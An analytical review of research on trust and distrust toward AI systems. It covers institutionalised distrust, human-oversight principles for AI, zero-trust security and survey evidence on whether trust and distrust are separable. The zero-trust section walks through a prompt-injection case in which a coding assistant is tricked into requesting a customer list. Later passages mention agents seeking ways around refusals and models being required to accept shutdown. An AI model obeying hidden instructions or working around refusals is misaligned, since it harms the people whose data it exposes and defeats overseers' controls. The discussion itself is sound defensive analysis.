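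The distinction affects who can sensibly be asked to trust. In *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, Luhmann (2000) reserves the word "trust" for situations in which a person could have chosen otherwise. Someone who buys a used car, for example, will regret the decision if the car turns out to be bad. Where people do not consider alternatives, he speaks of confidence. Most people walk down the street confident that no car will swerve into them, and if one did, they would blame something other than their own choice. Paaßen and colleagues infer that, on Luhmann's terms, it makes no sense to expect trust from people whom an AI system merely affects. These people can still examine and criticise the institutions that use it.

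A danger can become a risk if people gain a way to avoid it. Luhmann's example is elections, which to some extent turn confidence in politicians into trust, at least for voters whose party wins. The question of trust would arise for the customer only if she could move to an insurer that did not use the score, because staying would then be her own decision. In Luhmann's terms, a company that asks customers to trust its AI system without offering them an alternative is asking for confidence.

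Luhmann writes of people deciding between trust and distrust, so someone with no decision to make would seem unable to trust or distrust. Paaßen and colleagues nevertheless call the customer's attitude distrust, which is reasonable if distrust is an expectation of harm that leads a person to hold back, watch or check. The customer cannot hold back, but she can ask for her data, compare her premium with other people's or complain to a regulator.

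How much a person's distrust can achieve depends on their knowledge and circumstances. Paaßen and colleagues stress that distrust has to rest on something else the person trusts. A doctor can doubt a system's diagnosis because she trusts her own experience with the disease, and a computer scientist might doubt it because of an artefact in the image. Many people have neither kind of knowledge. Others have it but cannot act on it, because their employer requires them to follow the system or because it assesses them for a welfare payment they need. Paaßen and colleagues therefore accept that individual distrust is a limited remedy and that some problems need institutional or regulatory approaches.

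They also consider the objection that distrust delays useful systems. An institution might reasonably ask how long it has to wait for everyone to get over their unease. They reply that many current uses of AI are questionable enough to justify a delay, and point to past cases of discrimination and surveillance. The reply is plausible for those uses, but they don't say when the waiting should end. Healthy distrust may include an intuition that a person cannot yet put into words, so an institution could have trouble showing that it had addressed that distrust.

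### Both attitudes towards the same task

Many examples of simultaneous trust and distrust involve two tasks. Lewicki, for instance, trusts his wife to look after the children but not to clean the office. The domain-specific trust described by Schoorman, Mayer and Davis already covers such cases. According to Saunders and colleagues, the three also thought it unlikely that anyone could sustain both trust and distrust towards a person in general.

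A real test of whether someone can trust and distrust a system at once requires both attitudes towards the same task. D'Cruz, following the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit, thinks this is impossible, and he is clearly right about some matters. A lawyer who asks a chatbot for a precedent cannot be confident that a particular citation is real and also confident that it is invented. She may feel both hope and fear about it. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies drew on research into such ambivalence, but having mixed feelings about an uncertain fact does not mean holding two confident expectations.

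Trust and distrust can both be high when a task can go well in one way and badly in another. Suppose one legal research tool finds nine of the ten relevant precedents in a typical search but adds three that do not exist, while another finds only two of the ten but never invents any. A lawyer would have high hopes and high fears about the first tool, and low hopes and low fears about the second. If asked how willing she is to rely on each, she might give the same lukewarm answer about both. But she should use the first tool and look up everything it cites, and she has little reason to use the second, even though its results need little checking.

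A defender of one scale can say that finding precedents and citing only real ones are two tasks, so the lawyer has high trust in the system for one and low trust for the other. But someone can give this reply whenever a hope and a fear concern different outcomes, by calling the outcomes different tasks. A defender who does this every time avoids counterexamples but ends up recording benefits and harms separately, as the two-scale view recommends, so the two views have much the same practical result for a designer.

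They could still differ as accounts of what goes on in people's minds. Guo and colleagues describe an intermediate model, in which trust and distrust are ends of one scale with a neutral region between them that some researchers call suspicion. A suspicious person looks for more evidence before accepting or rejecting what she is told. On this model, the lawyer who checks citations is undecided about the tool. One test would be to show her that the tool now finds all ten precedents, without telling her anything about the invented ones. Her fear of invented precedents should shrink as her overall opinion improves if she has a single attitude, but it can stay the same if her trust and distrust are separate. The existing tests rely mostly on questionnaires, and their results are disputed.

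### Distrust of something without intentions

The 1998 account of distrust is also difficult to apply to machines. Lewicki, McAllister and Bies included in it a tendency to attribute sinister intentions to the other party, but a transcription tool has no intentions towards the clerk who uses it. As D'Cruz explains, the philosopher Katherine Hawley holds that people distrust a colleague over a task when they think he has committed himself to it but do not count on him to follow through. Hawley does not rely on her colleagues to buy her champagne next Friday, but it would be wrong to say she distrusts them, because they never committed themselves to buying any. If software cannot make commitments, then on Hawley's account users can decline to rely on it but cannot distrust it.

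This difficulty does not arise for the insurer, because people run the company and it makes commitments to its customers. Distrust of an AI system is often distrust of whoever built or deployed it, and in those cases the distrust needs no special justification.

Distrusting the machine itself does not require assuming that it has motives. Schul and colleagues describe distrust as the state people are in when they cannot take appearances at face value. They say this usually results from a conflict of interests, but sometimes only from a sense that something is not normal. A fluent answer from a chatbot that invents facts fits this description. Paaßen and colleagues also want a concept of distrust that does not treat AI as a person, and they argue that reasons to distrust AI typically arise where there is no bad intention.

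Setting aside intentions has a drawback. People have a lifetime of practice at noticing when others are dishonest, but Paaßen and colleagues doubt that the mechanisms behind this skill help much with AI. The clerk cannot tell from the tone of a transcript which sentences the tool has invented. She has to know from her own or someone else's testing that it tends to invent them, for example when the recording is noisy.

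An organisation can be more suspicious of its software than of its staff, because distrust between people does damage. Someone who learns she was wrongly distrusted may be owed an apology. Lewicki and colleagues describe how managers who monitor their employees signal distrust and receive it in return, which can start a cycle that is hard to stop. A clerk can check a transcription tool's work without offending anyone, and she loses only her time and the correct sentences she wrongly rejects.

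## The case for placing distrust in institutions

A clerk who checks every transcript against its recording has to stay suspicious of the transcription tool all day, even when she is tired or in a hurry. Supporters of the third position would build that distrust into rules and roles instead, and they think people protected this way can safely trust the systems and colleagues they work with. The idea comes from political thought and long predates AI.

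### Designing for knaves

Eighteenth-century political writers had a maxim that anyone designing a constitution should suppose every man a knave who pursues only his private interest. The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Independency of Parliament* (1741), explained their reasoning that without such a design, a people's only security is the goodwill of its rulers, which is no security at all. Hume accepted the maxim but found it strange that it should be "true in politics" when it is "false in fact".

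He attributed the oddity to how people behave in groups. Concern for honour restrains a person who acts alone. But a politician who does wrong on behalf of his party can count on the party's approval, and he soon learns to ignore what his opponents say. Majority voting makes this worse. If 51 members of a 100-seat senate follow a selfish interest, they win every vote, and the senate behaves as though all 100 were selfish.

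Hume advised readers to ask whether the division of power in a government makes each body's separate interest coincide with the public's. When he applied this test to Britain, he found that the official checks did very little. The House of Commons alone could grant money, so it could have forced the crown to give up its powers one by one, and the king's veto had become little more than a formality. In his view, the Commons held back because the crown had offices to give away and many members wanted them. His opponents called this corruption. He thought that some of it kept the constitution in balance, although he admitted that nobody could easily say how much. An organisation could similarly examine its own checks on AI by asking what each reviewer gains or loses by stopping an output.

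Alexander Hamilton took the maxim from Hume, but the best-known American version of the argument is in *Federalist No. 51*, a 1788 newspaper essay usually credited to James Madison. If men were angels, Madison wrote, they would need no government, and if angels governed, nobody would need to control them. He therefore wanted to give the members of each branch both the powers and the personal motives to resist the others: "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition." He still regarded the voters as the main control on a government and called these arrangements "auxiliary precautions".

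Neither argument requires believing that a particular official is dishonest. People write a constitution before they know who will hold office under it, so its rules have to work even for a bad officeholder. A company that connects an AI agent (a system that takes actions itself to carry out tasks) to its computers is in a similar position. The company will probably replace the agent's underlying model several times, and a rule based on the current model's good record may not suit its successor.

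### How institutional distrust might produce trust

Braithwaite (1998) combined this tradition with a concern for everyday relationships. Distrust sours personal relations and workplaces, so he wanted people to trust each other as much as possible in daily life. Because more trust also makes a breach more likely, he proposed building distrust so deeply into institutions that people can trust one another without much danger.

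His essay also discusses the regulatory pyramid, an idea he had developed earlier with Ian Ayres. A regulator starts at the bottom by trying to persuade a firm to comply. If that fails, it moves up to warnings, then to fines and eventually to withdrawing the firm's licence. Because the regulator has severe sanctions in reserve, it can begin by treating the firm as honest.

The sociologist Piotr Sztompka (1997), in *Trust, distrust and the paradox of democracy*, made a similar claim about whole societies, which he stated as two paradoxes. The first is that democracy breeds a culture of trust by institutionalising distrust. Elections, fixed terms and independent courts guard against rulers behaving badly, so citizens risk less by trusting them. The second is that this works best when people use these protections sparingly, only after significant breaches of trust, so that institutional distrust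 remains a "potential insurance of trustworthiness".

The tenant who gets every promise in writing shows how both paradoxes might work on a small scale. In England, the law requires a landlord to place a tenant's deposit in a protection scheme, which can settle disputes over it. That protection lets her rent from a stranger without treating him as a likely thief. Most tenants never need to bring a dispute. If half of them did, the scheme would still protect their money, but so many disputes would hardly suggest that landlords and tenants trusted each other.

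A protection can work even if people use it sparingly, but it can lose its effect if it falls out of use. When Hume wrote, no British monarch had vetoed a bill for over thirty years, and the veto no longer restrained anyone. A control for stopping an AI agent could also become ineffective if nobody has tried it since installation. The organisation can avoid this by holding drills, as it would for a fire.

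Whether institutional distrust causes trust is much less certain than the theory suggests. In *Worrying about trust*, Sztompka later found it puzzling that trust in rulers had consistently declined while democracy spread across the world. One possible explanation is that the protections mainly help citizens trust each other. Another is that democracy is partly meant to reduce trust in rulers. Warren, in his *Introduction* to *Democracy and Trust*, points out that liberal democracy emerged from distrust of political and clerical authorities, and that more democracy has meant more oversight of them and less trust in them.

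*Whom Can We Trust?*, a volume from a long research project on trust, also favours institutionalised distrust of government, provided that institutions are transparent enough for wary citizens to monitor them usefully and that distrust does not become so deep and widespread that cooperation breaks down. The first condition implies that institutions cannot replace individual suspicion entirely. Most people may be able to stop worrying about an official or an AI system, but only if others keep watching.

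### Distrust of the human overseers

Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, applied this theory to AI. Laux mainly distrusts the people who oversee AI systems, and the systems themselves only indirectly. The European Union's AI Act, then still a draft, required people to be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively but gave little guidance on how. Laux cites a 2022 survey by Ben Green, which concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight functions that policies assign to them. He also cites an experiment by Naomi Aoki, in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they heard that a human was involved in its decisions. Ineffective oversight may therefore be worse than none, because it can lead the public to trust a system that nobody is properly checking.

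Laux distinguishes first-degree overseers, who can change a decision before it is made, from second-degree overseers, such as auditors and appeal bodies, who can only correct it later. A doctor who receives a diagnosis from an AI system and decides on the treatment is a first-degree overseer, and so is a judge who reads an algorithm's estimate of a defendant's risk. At Meta, content moderators who decide whether to remove a post are first-degree overseers, while the company's Oversight Board, which hears appeals, is a second-degree one.

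Fully automated systems are harder to classify. A bank's software may cancel every card payment that it rates as at least 90% likely to be fraudulent. Nobody reviews a payment before the software cancels it, but the developers influenced every cancellation by choosing 90%, and a threshold of 70% would have cancelled more payments. Laux would decide case by case whether developers should have oversight duties of their own. He thinks they should if a system keeps changing in ways that would make oversight by its users largely ineffective. If users can only press a stop button, he says, the legal requirement for human oversight would amount to very little.

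Both kinds of overseer can fail because they lack competence or have bad incentives. A caseworker may not understand the system, or may be too bored or short of time to form her own judgement. An auditor may go easy on a company that could hire him again. To address these problems, Laux condenses twelve democratic principles from Sztompka's work into six. He intends them mainly for public institutions, though he thinks they are relevant to private companies too.

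In one simple example, an AI system at a city benefits office flags claims that look fraudulent, caseworkers decide whether to stop the payments, and an outside firm audits the whole process each year. Some of the measures in the table are Laux's own suggestions, and others apply his principles to the office.

| Principle | What could go wrong without it | A form it could take in the benefits office |
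|---|---|---|
| Justification | Overseers cannot do the job | Before launch, the office tests whether caseworkers notice wrong flags, and publishes the results |
| Periodical mandates | Auditors grow too close to the organisation they audit | A different firm takes over the audit every three years |
| Collective decisions | One overseer is biased, mistaken or corrupt | Three caseworkers vote before the office stops a payment |
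| Limited competence (legal powers) of institutions | An oversight body expands its own powers | The auditor reports faults, and a separate authority decides on penalties |
| Justiciability and accountability | Overseers who fail face no consequences | Claimants can appeal to an independent panel, and can sue over negligent oversight |
| Transparency | Human involvement is only apparent | The office publishes how often caseworkers overrule the system and how long they spend on each case |

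Justification is the most demanding principle, because it requires evidence that oversight works before a public body relies on it. Green proposed that public bodies run experiments on people and algorithms working together if no such evidence exists. Laux largely agrees, but notes that the results are easier to judge in some fields than in others. Almost everyone accepts deaths and injuries as a measure of safety, but the staff of the benefits office might disagree about what a fair decision is, and so about whether caseworkers make the system fairer.

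For collective decisions, Laux quotes Braithwaite's example of a jury of twelve, which institutionalises the suspicion that some jurors are corruptible without requiring jurors to suspect one another. The same arrangement can reduce honest mistakes. If three caseworkers judge independently and each agrees with a false flag 20% of the time, a majority will do so only 10.4% of the time. If one caseworker in ten would take a bribe, a randomly chosen panel of three has a 2.8% chance of including at least two who would, which is enough for a majority.

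The calculation for mistakes depends heavily on the caseworkers erring independently. All three see the same flag from the same system, and if it misleads one of them, it may well mislead the others. In the extreme case, where they always make the same mistakes, the panel is wrong 20% of the time, as often as a single caseworker, and costs three times as much. Bribes are more likely to be independent of each other, unless a manager pressures the whole team. Laux likewise predicts that every principle will improve incentives where it applies, but he is less sure how collective decisions will affect competence, since groups can also amplify their members' errors. The draft Act required two people to confirm the results of certain biometric systems, and he considers two almost always too few to improve accuracy.

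Rotating auditors may reduce competence, because each new firm has to learn how the system works. Laux suggests combining some rotation with a minimum standard of skill. He offers all of this as a framework and has not tested it.

The principles also leave open who checks the second-degree overseers. Laux suggests that competition between oversight providers could help, and compares it to the rivalry between Airbus, which built systems that could override the pilot, and Boeing, which let the pilot override the system. The comparison seems doubtful, because airlines want aircraft that don't crash, but a developer that chooses its own auditor may prefer a lenient one. Competition could therefore push standards down. Having a regulator assign the auditors would probably work better.

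### Whom or what to distrust

Arguments for institutional distrust are easier to assess if they name its target. With AI there are at least four:

- The model may make mistakes, obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, or act in ways its developers did not intend. Limits on its access and tests of its output address these problems.
- The developer may release a system too early or conceal its faults. Outside testing and legal liability give it reasons not to.
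- The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system, may use it against the people it affects. They may need rights of appeal and disclosure, or an outside auditor who looks at how the organisation uses the system as well as at the software.
- The overseer may be unable or unwilling to check properly, and most of Laux's principles are about this.

A check on one target of distrust may do nothing about problems in another. The health insurer's scoring system, for example, had an accurate certificate, but customers still overpaid because of how the staff used the scores. An audit of the premiums might have helped them where a better certificate would not. One company can also develop the system, deploy it and employ its overseers, in which case its internal checks are only as independent as its managers allow.

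### Zero trust in computer security

Engineers have their own version of institutional distrust, called zero trust. Traditional network security resembled an office building with a guard at the front door and no locks inside. An attacker who stole one employee's password could often move from one system to the next. In 2020 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described the alternative in *Zero Trust Architecture* (Special Publication 800-207). An organisation using this approach does not trust users or devices merely because they are on its network or because it owns the device.

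Every request for access instead goes to a program called the policy engine, which grants or refuses access based on who or what is asking, the condition of the device, the sensitivity of the data and sometimes recent behaviour. A second component sets up or closes the connection, and a third enforces the decision at the point of access. Permission lasts for one session and does not carry over to other data. Under the principle of least privilege, the user or program receives only the rights it needs for the task.

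For example, the programmer might ask her coding assistant to fix an error in the company's billing software. The policy engine temporarily lets it read the billing code and edit a separate copy. While working, the assistant opens a file in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address. The assistant may obey and request the list, but the policy engine will deny the request, even if nobody has noticed the hidden instruction, because the task does not require access to customers' records.

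The name "zero trust" is a slight exaggeration. The 2020 publication calls the policy engine's decision process a "trust algorithm", and the process does grant small, temporary amounts of trust based on evidence. This is much like calibration. The main difference is that software makes the decision, and the programmer's confidence in her assistant doesn't affect it.

Zero trust is limited because it controls access but not the quality of the work. The assistant has permission to edit the billing code, so it can introduce a new error there without breaking any rule. The 2020 publication also warned that an attacker might induce a software agent to do something the attacker had no right to do. Least privilege reduces the damage from such an attack, but a very useful agent will usually have some rights that an attacker would want.

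NIST is still working out how to apply these ideas to AI agents. In its February 2026 concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks how zero-trust principles can govern what agents may do, whether permissions can change as an agent's situation changes, and whether an agent should have a fixed identity or one that lasts only for a task. On its web page (NIST, 2026), it invited comments until April 2, including on ways to prevent prompt injection, the use of hidden instructions to trick an agent. The paper drew over 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a November conference session on NIST's next steps.

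Least privilege is probably difficult to apply partly because someone has to know in advance what a task involves. A payroll program does the same thing every month, so the access it needs is easy to list. An agent asked to find out why sales have fallen might have good reason to look at almost anything. Giving it broad access abandons least privilege, but if its access is narrow, it will keep asking people for more, and they may start approving its requests without reading them.

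The NIST project would also leave some people unprotected. According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the project would focus on businesses that can see and control the agents in their own systems. Such controls protect a business from its agents but do little for a customer who objects to how the business uses those agents.

*Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, September 2026) reports that Microsoft's draft code for its models puts human control ahead of capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The models would have to accept shutdown, and fail at a task if they could complete it only by getting around the rules. At the time of the report, Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned for a revised version to guide development from 2027. Such a code can make a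 model more trustworthy if the training succeeds. If the training fails, the code itself will not stop a prohibited command, but a database set up to reject that command will.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made a proposal closer to zero trust the following month. According to The Next Web's *Satya Nadella says companies should treat AI models as insider risks* (October 2026), he argued that companies should treat advanced models like any powerful insider, who may make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He also wanted an authorised person to be able to stop a model at any point in a task.

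Banks already treat some of their staff this way. Many limit how much money a trader can risk and require her to take a holiday while colleagues handle her accounts, even when the bank has no reason to suspect her. A trader also knows that fraud could end her career, but it isn't clear that any threat would restrain a model in the same way, so a company has to rely more on limiting what the model can do. Both of Microsoft's proposals address distrust of models, so someone who distrusts Microsoft itself would need protection from outside the company.

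### Whether control breeds distrust

A common objection is that control damages the trust it is meant to support. Lewicki and colleagues, for example, describe managers who monitor their employees and are distrusted in return. If the objection is right, Braithwaite's division of labour would fail, because the distrust built into the rules would spread to the people who work under them.

Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld tested how control affects effort in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). They paired participants as principals and agents. Each agent had 120 points and decided how many to give up, and the principal received two points for every one given. Before the agent decided, the principal could leave the choice free or impose a minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version of the experiment. A purely selfish agent gives nothing when free to choose, so a minimum ought to help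 the principal.

With a minimum of 5 points, agents gave about 25 points on average when the principal left them free and about 12 when the principal imposed the minimum. Control therefore cut the principal's average income from about 50 points to about 24. With a minimum of 10, agents gave about 23 points when left free and between 17 and 18 under control. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a restriction of their freedom.

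Later experiments found a weaker effect. *Hidden Costs of Control* (2012), by Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner, repeated the versions with minimums of 5 and 10 four times, with 476 participants in all. Some agents again gave less under control, but the loss was usually too small to cancel out the benefit of the minimum. *Legitimacy of Control* (2011), by Wendelin Schnedler and Radovan Vadovic, found lower hidden costs when the control did not single out a particular agent, or when it protected something the principal already owned.

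These experiments used small sums and strangers, so they show that hidden costs can occur but not how large they would be in a benefits office. Research on regulation doesn't settle the question either. *Regulatory Design, Trust, and Voluntary Compliance* considers whether rules might crowd out people's own motivation to comply, but finds a significant gap in research on how trust and regulation affect each other.

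Guo and colleagues suggest that distrusting beliefs and distrusting behaviour may have different effects. A firm that believes its partner will cheat may withhold important knowledge, and the partner becomes distrustful in return. If the firm instead writes strict terms into the contract, the partner may commit to the relationship to win the firm's confidence, and trust can then grow on both sides. Guo and colleagues raise this as a question for research, and their own review lists monitoring and surveillance among the causes of distrust. The suggestion is still plausible, because a partner can prove itself by meeting strict terms but can't respond to suspicion that the firm never voices.

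The objection applies only partly to AI. As far as anyone knows, an agent does not put less effort into its next task because a database refused its last request. It may look for a way around the refusal, the problem Microsoft's draft code addresses, but that is different from resenting it.

Staff and reviewers can resent control as much as the agents in Falk and Kosfeld's experiment did. A caseworker may see the system's access limits as a judgement on the software, but she could easily see an audit of her own decisions as a judgement on her. If auditors check only the cases in which she overruled the system, she will soon learn that the safest choice is never to overrule it, and the office will lose the independent judgement it employs her for. Also auditing cases in which she agreed with the system would remove much of her incentive to defer to it. Schnedler and Vadovic's results suggest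 that she would mind the audit less if it covered her managers too.

An organisation can follow both Sztompka's advice to use institutional distrust sparingly and zero trust, in which software checks every request, if it checks its machines constantly and its people only occasionally. A small random sample of a person's work can be enough to reveal serious problems. A caseworker might handle 50 flagged claims a day, one of which a colleague picks at random and decides again. Over 20 working days, the colleague has a 99% chance of finding at least one error if the caseworker gets 20% of her cases wrong, and a 33% chance if she is careful and gets only 2% wrong, assuming that the colleague recognises errors. One error is therefore weak evidence of poor work, and the office would do better to respond as Braithwaite's regulator would, with a conversation and perhaps a larger sample before any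 penalty.

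## Are trust and distrust separable?

The advice that users should both trust and distrust an AI system assumes that a person's trust and distrust can be high at the same time. A rule that stops an AI agent from deleting data works the same way whether or not this is true. Researchers have tested the assumption on employees, shoppers and people who deal with regulators, and more recently on people who watched AI systems succeed or fail.

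### Three models and their predictions

Guo and colleagues sort theories of trust and distrust into three models: one-scale, two-scale, and neutral-middle. The neutral-middle model has a single scale with a central region where a person neither trusts nor distrusts.

In *Trust and distrust in public governance settings*, Verhoest, Latusek and colleagues (2024) worked out what each model predicts for a survey with separate questions about trust and distrust. They added a prediction about perceived trustworthiness.

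| Model | Combinations that should occur | Correlation between trust and distrust | Correlation between perceived trustworthiness and distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scale | The more trust, the less distrust, in strict proportion | Close to −1 | Strongly negative |
| Neutral middle | Trust without distrust, distrust without trust, or neither | Negative, moderate to strong | Moderately negative |
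| Two scales | Any, including high trust with high distrust | Weak or none | Weak or none |

If trust and distrust scores have a correlation of −1, researchers can calculate a person's distrust score exactly from their trust score. With a correlation of 0, the trust score is little or no help in predicting the distrust score.

These predictions are harder to tell apart than they appear in the table. The two-scale model allows every combination of answers, so answers from respondents who misread a question can easily seem to support it. The neutral-middle model can also produce a fairly weak correlation. Suppose eleven users each have a single attitude to a chatbot, one at each whole number from −5 to +5. The user at +3 reports a trust score of 3 and a distrust score of 0, and the user at −3 reports the reverse. Across all eleven, the two scores correlate at only −0.59. A correlation of that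 size counts against the one-scale model but does not distinguish between the other two. To distinguish between those two, a researcher has to find people who score high on both trust and distrust.

Those people must also have the same party and the same moment in mind. Guo and colleagues point out that a firm's accountants may trust a partner whom its sales team distrusts, or a firm may enter an alliance distrusting its partner and come to trust it later. A survey that averaged over departments or years could find plenty of both trust and distrust at a firm where no individual ever held both at once.

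### Employees, regulators and citizens

Saunders and colleagues looked for such people among the staff of two UK councils that were reorganising, only one of which had avoided compulsory redundancies. Each employee sorted 49 cards, each naming a feeling, by how strongly they felt it about the changes. Two of the cards said "trusting" and "distrustful", but the researchers did not mention trust beforehand. They then interviewed each employee for about an hour. Eight of the 64 employees were talking about more than one party, so the researchers left them out.

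Twenty-six of the remaining 56 felt trusting but not distrustful, 18 felt distrustful but not trusting, and 11 felt neither. Only one felt both, and she felt each just "to some extent". She trusted her employer because it had kept redundancies low, and distrusted it because it seemed to hold back information.

Saunders and colleagues conclude that trust and distrust are separate but rarely coexist. Their counts arguably fit the neutral-middle model better than either of the theories they compared. The 11 employees who felt neither are a problem for the one-scale model. The two-scale model allows for them, but its supporters expected high trust and high distrust to occur together often, and nobody in the sample combined them. The sample was small, though, and was mostly junior and middle-ranking staff. Senior managers might be more ambivalent. Some employees may also have avoided choosing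 both cards because the two words sound contradictory.

In the same study, nine of the ten employees who felt strong trust and no distrust also chose the card "vigilant", which the two-scale theory treats as a sign of distrust. One explained that they were watching for opportunities. A technician trusted colleagues but held "a little back just to make sure". People evidently watch and check for reasons other than expecting harm, so a researcher who sees a user checking an AI system's output cannot infer that the user distrusts it.

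Verhoest and colleagues analysed a much larger sample of 752 survey responses from people in nine countries who dealt professionally with regulators of finance, food safety or data protection, including politicians, civil servants and managers at regulated companies. High trust and high distrust did occur together, and trust and distrust had only a limited negative correlation. Perceived trustworthiness was closely associated with trust but had little or no association with distrust. These results held when the researchers controlled for country, sector and type of respondent.

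This is probably the best survey evidence for two scales, but much of it depends on a single new question about distrust. Random error in people's answers weakens every correlation. If half the variation in the answers to each of two questions is random, a true correlation of −1 will show up as only −0.5. An unreliable distrust question would therefore correlate weakly with both trust and trustworthiness, which is what Verhoest and colleagues found. Respondents may also have taken the question to be about watchfulness, a term the paper lists among its keywords. A food company's compliance manager can trust the regulator completely and still watch closely for its next decision, much like the vigilant council employees.

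There is less evidence about ordinary citizens because the big international surveys ask people how much they trust an institution and treat a low score as distrust, so researchers cannot use them to tell whether distrust is a separate attitude (Van de Walle and Six, 2013, *Trust and distrust as distinct concepts*). Van de Walle and Six present no new data, but they take the many "don't know" and middle-of-the-scale answers as evidence of ambivalence. However, someone who neither trusts nor distrusts the government would presumably give the same answers.

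### Different causes and different effects

Evidence about what causes trust and distrust can be more informative than a correlation between their scores. If trust and distrust are opposite ends of one scale, anything that raises trust should lower distrust by a matching amount.

Sitkin and Roth proposed in 1993 that trust and distrust have different causes. According to Van de Walle and Six, Sitkin and Roth argued that an organisation's trust in an employee depends on whether he completes his tasks reliably, while distrust arises when his values seem to conflict with the organisation's. Similarly, a programmer might lose trust in a coding assistant that makes mistakes, but distrust one that writes sound code and keeps steering her towards its maker's paid services. If Sitkin and Roth are right, better code would not reduce that distrust.

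Political trust and distrust also emerged as two separate attitudes in survey data from eight European countries, according to a talk announcement from the University of Antwerp (2026). Distrust depended particularly on whether people thought procedures were fair. Satisfaction with outcomes mattered for trust but less for distrust.

Findings differ on which qualities affect trust and which affect distrust. In a 2006 study of online shopping, Cho found that a seller's benevolence mainly built trust, while its competence mainly reduced distrust. This nearly reverses the view of Sitkin and Roth, who had linked competence to trust, although Van de Walle and Six say that it appears to confirm that view. The setting may explain the difference, since a shop that cannot process payments properly puts its customers' money at risk.

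According to *Integrating Distrust Antecedents and Consequences in Organizational Life* (Camblor and Alcover, 2019), McKnight and Chervany reviewed 65 articles and found that the causes of distrust (incompetence, ill will and dishonesty) are the opposites of the causes of trust. Camblor and Alcover asked 38 professionals what had made them distrust people and organisations at work, and the answers included causes beyond these three. However, Camblor and Alcover did not ask the same people what had made them trust, so the longer list doesn't show that the causes of trust and distrust differ.

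Guo and colleagues describe a more concrete example from Ou and Sia (2009). An online camera shop can build trust by giving photography tips, but few customers would become suspicious of a shop without them. Broken links on the payment pages make customers wary, but working links don't make them trust the shop more. Ou and Sia found that features needed to complete a purchase mainly affected distrust, while features that added value mainly affected trust.

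Those who think trust and distrust lie on a single scale have a good reply to this. If one thermometer works only above 20 degrees and another only below, warming a room from 22 to 25 degrees moves the first and not the second, although the room has only one temperature. In the same way, a trust questionnaire might register small improvements to a good shop, and a distrust questionnaire might register serious faults in a bad one, even if customers' trust and distrust are a single attitude.

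A change that raised trust and distrust together would be much harder to explain on one scale. Luhmann thought such a change was possible. An experimenter could look for it by giving lawyers a new version of a research tool that finds more of the relevant precedents but also invents more. If the lawyers became both more confident in its searches and more afraid of its citations, neither single-scale model could easily account for the result, unless its defenders treated searching and citing as separate tasks. Ou and Sia's finding does not show trust and distrust rising together. Neither does a 2008 experiment by Komiak and Benbasat, which Guo and colleagues count as evidence for two constructs. In that experiment, personalising an online recommendation tool raised trust and lowered distrust, which is consistent with a single scale.

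Studies of the consequences of trust and distrust have a similar weakness. Ou and Sia (2010) found that distrust lowered people's intention to buy by more than trust raised it, and Chang and Fang (2013) reported a comparable imbalance for risky behaviour online. Conchie and Donald (2006), whom Camblor and Alcover cite, found that distrust predicted safety performance at work better than trust did. These findings are all compatible with a single scale from distrust to trust on which the lower end matters more. For example, a shopper might buy equally readily from shops she rates 8 and 9 out of 10 for trust, but refuse to buy from one she rates 3.

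Guo and colleagues suggest a sharper test based on errors. A trusting person tends to miss real violations, and a distrustful person tends to see violations that aren't there. Someone who merely lacks trust should miss fewer violations than the trusting person and raise fewer false alarms than the distrustful one. An experimenter could compare users who have no opinion of an AI system with users who expect it to fail, and count the wrong answers each group accepts and the right answers it rejects.

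Dimoka (2010) scanned the brains of a small number of people and found that trust and distrust activated different areas. The areas for trust are associated with reward, prediction and uncertainty, and those for distrust with intense emotion and fear of loss. Trust and distrust also had different effects on the price premium a buyer would pay a seller. With so few participants, the result needs replicating before anyone relies on it. Even then, it would not settle whether trust and distrust are separable, because different brain activity is compatible with a single scale. For example, winning and losing money are opposite directions on one scale, but people may still process them differently.

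### What factor analysis finds for AI

The most direct evidence about AI comes from Scharowski and colleagues, who tested the most widely used questionnaire on trust in automation. In 2000, its designers, Jian, Bisantz and Drury, had treated trust and distrust as opposite ends of a single scale, because scores on the trust items and the distrust items correlated at −.95 to −.96.

In the new experiment, 1,485 people living in the United States each watched two videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each participant saw one system work well and the other fail. The failing chatbot claimed, for example, that 50 is bigger than 5,000, and the failing car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. Participants filled in the questionnaire after each video, which gave 2,970 sets of answers.

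Scharowski and colleagues analysed the answers with factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying quantities, or factors, that could explain why answers to different items correlate. Suppose a single attitude explains the correlation between a trust item and a distrust item. Neither item reflects the attitude perfectly, so the trust item correlates with it at 0.9 and the distrust item at −0.8. The two items should then correlate at 0.9 × −0.8 = −0.72.

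Now suppose trust and distrust are two factors that correlate at −0.7. The expected correlation between the items weakens to 0.9 × −0.7 × 0.8, or about −0.50. Items within each group would still correlate strongly, but the negative correlations between trust and distrust items would be weaker than if all the items measured one attitude.

In the confirmatory version of the method, a researcher specifies the factors in advance, and software finds the values that bring the model's predictions as close as possible to the real answers. Several indices then measure how well the model fits:

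- RMSEA measures how far the model is from fitting, with an allowance for its complexity. Zero is best.
- SRMR is the typical gap between the correlations that the model predicts and the ones in the data. Zero is best again.
- CFI measures how much better the model does than one in which no items are related. One is best.

| Index | Cut-off for a good fit | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
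| RMSEA | Below .06 | .157 | .103 |
| SRMR | .08 or less | .085 | .051 |
| CFI | .95 or more | .887 | .952 |

The one-factor model fails on every fit index. The two-factor model fits clearly better, although it has only one more adjustable value, the correlation between the factors. Scharowski and colleagues conclude that researchers should stop combining the items into a single score. They also report a correlation of −.70 between trust and distrust scores, much weaker than the nearly perfect negative correlation that Jian and colleagues had found.

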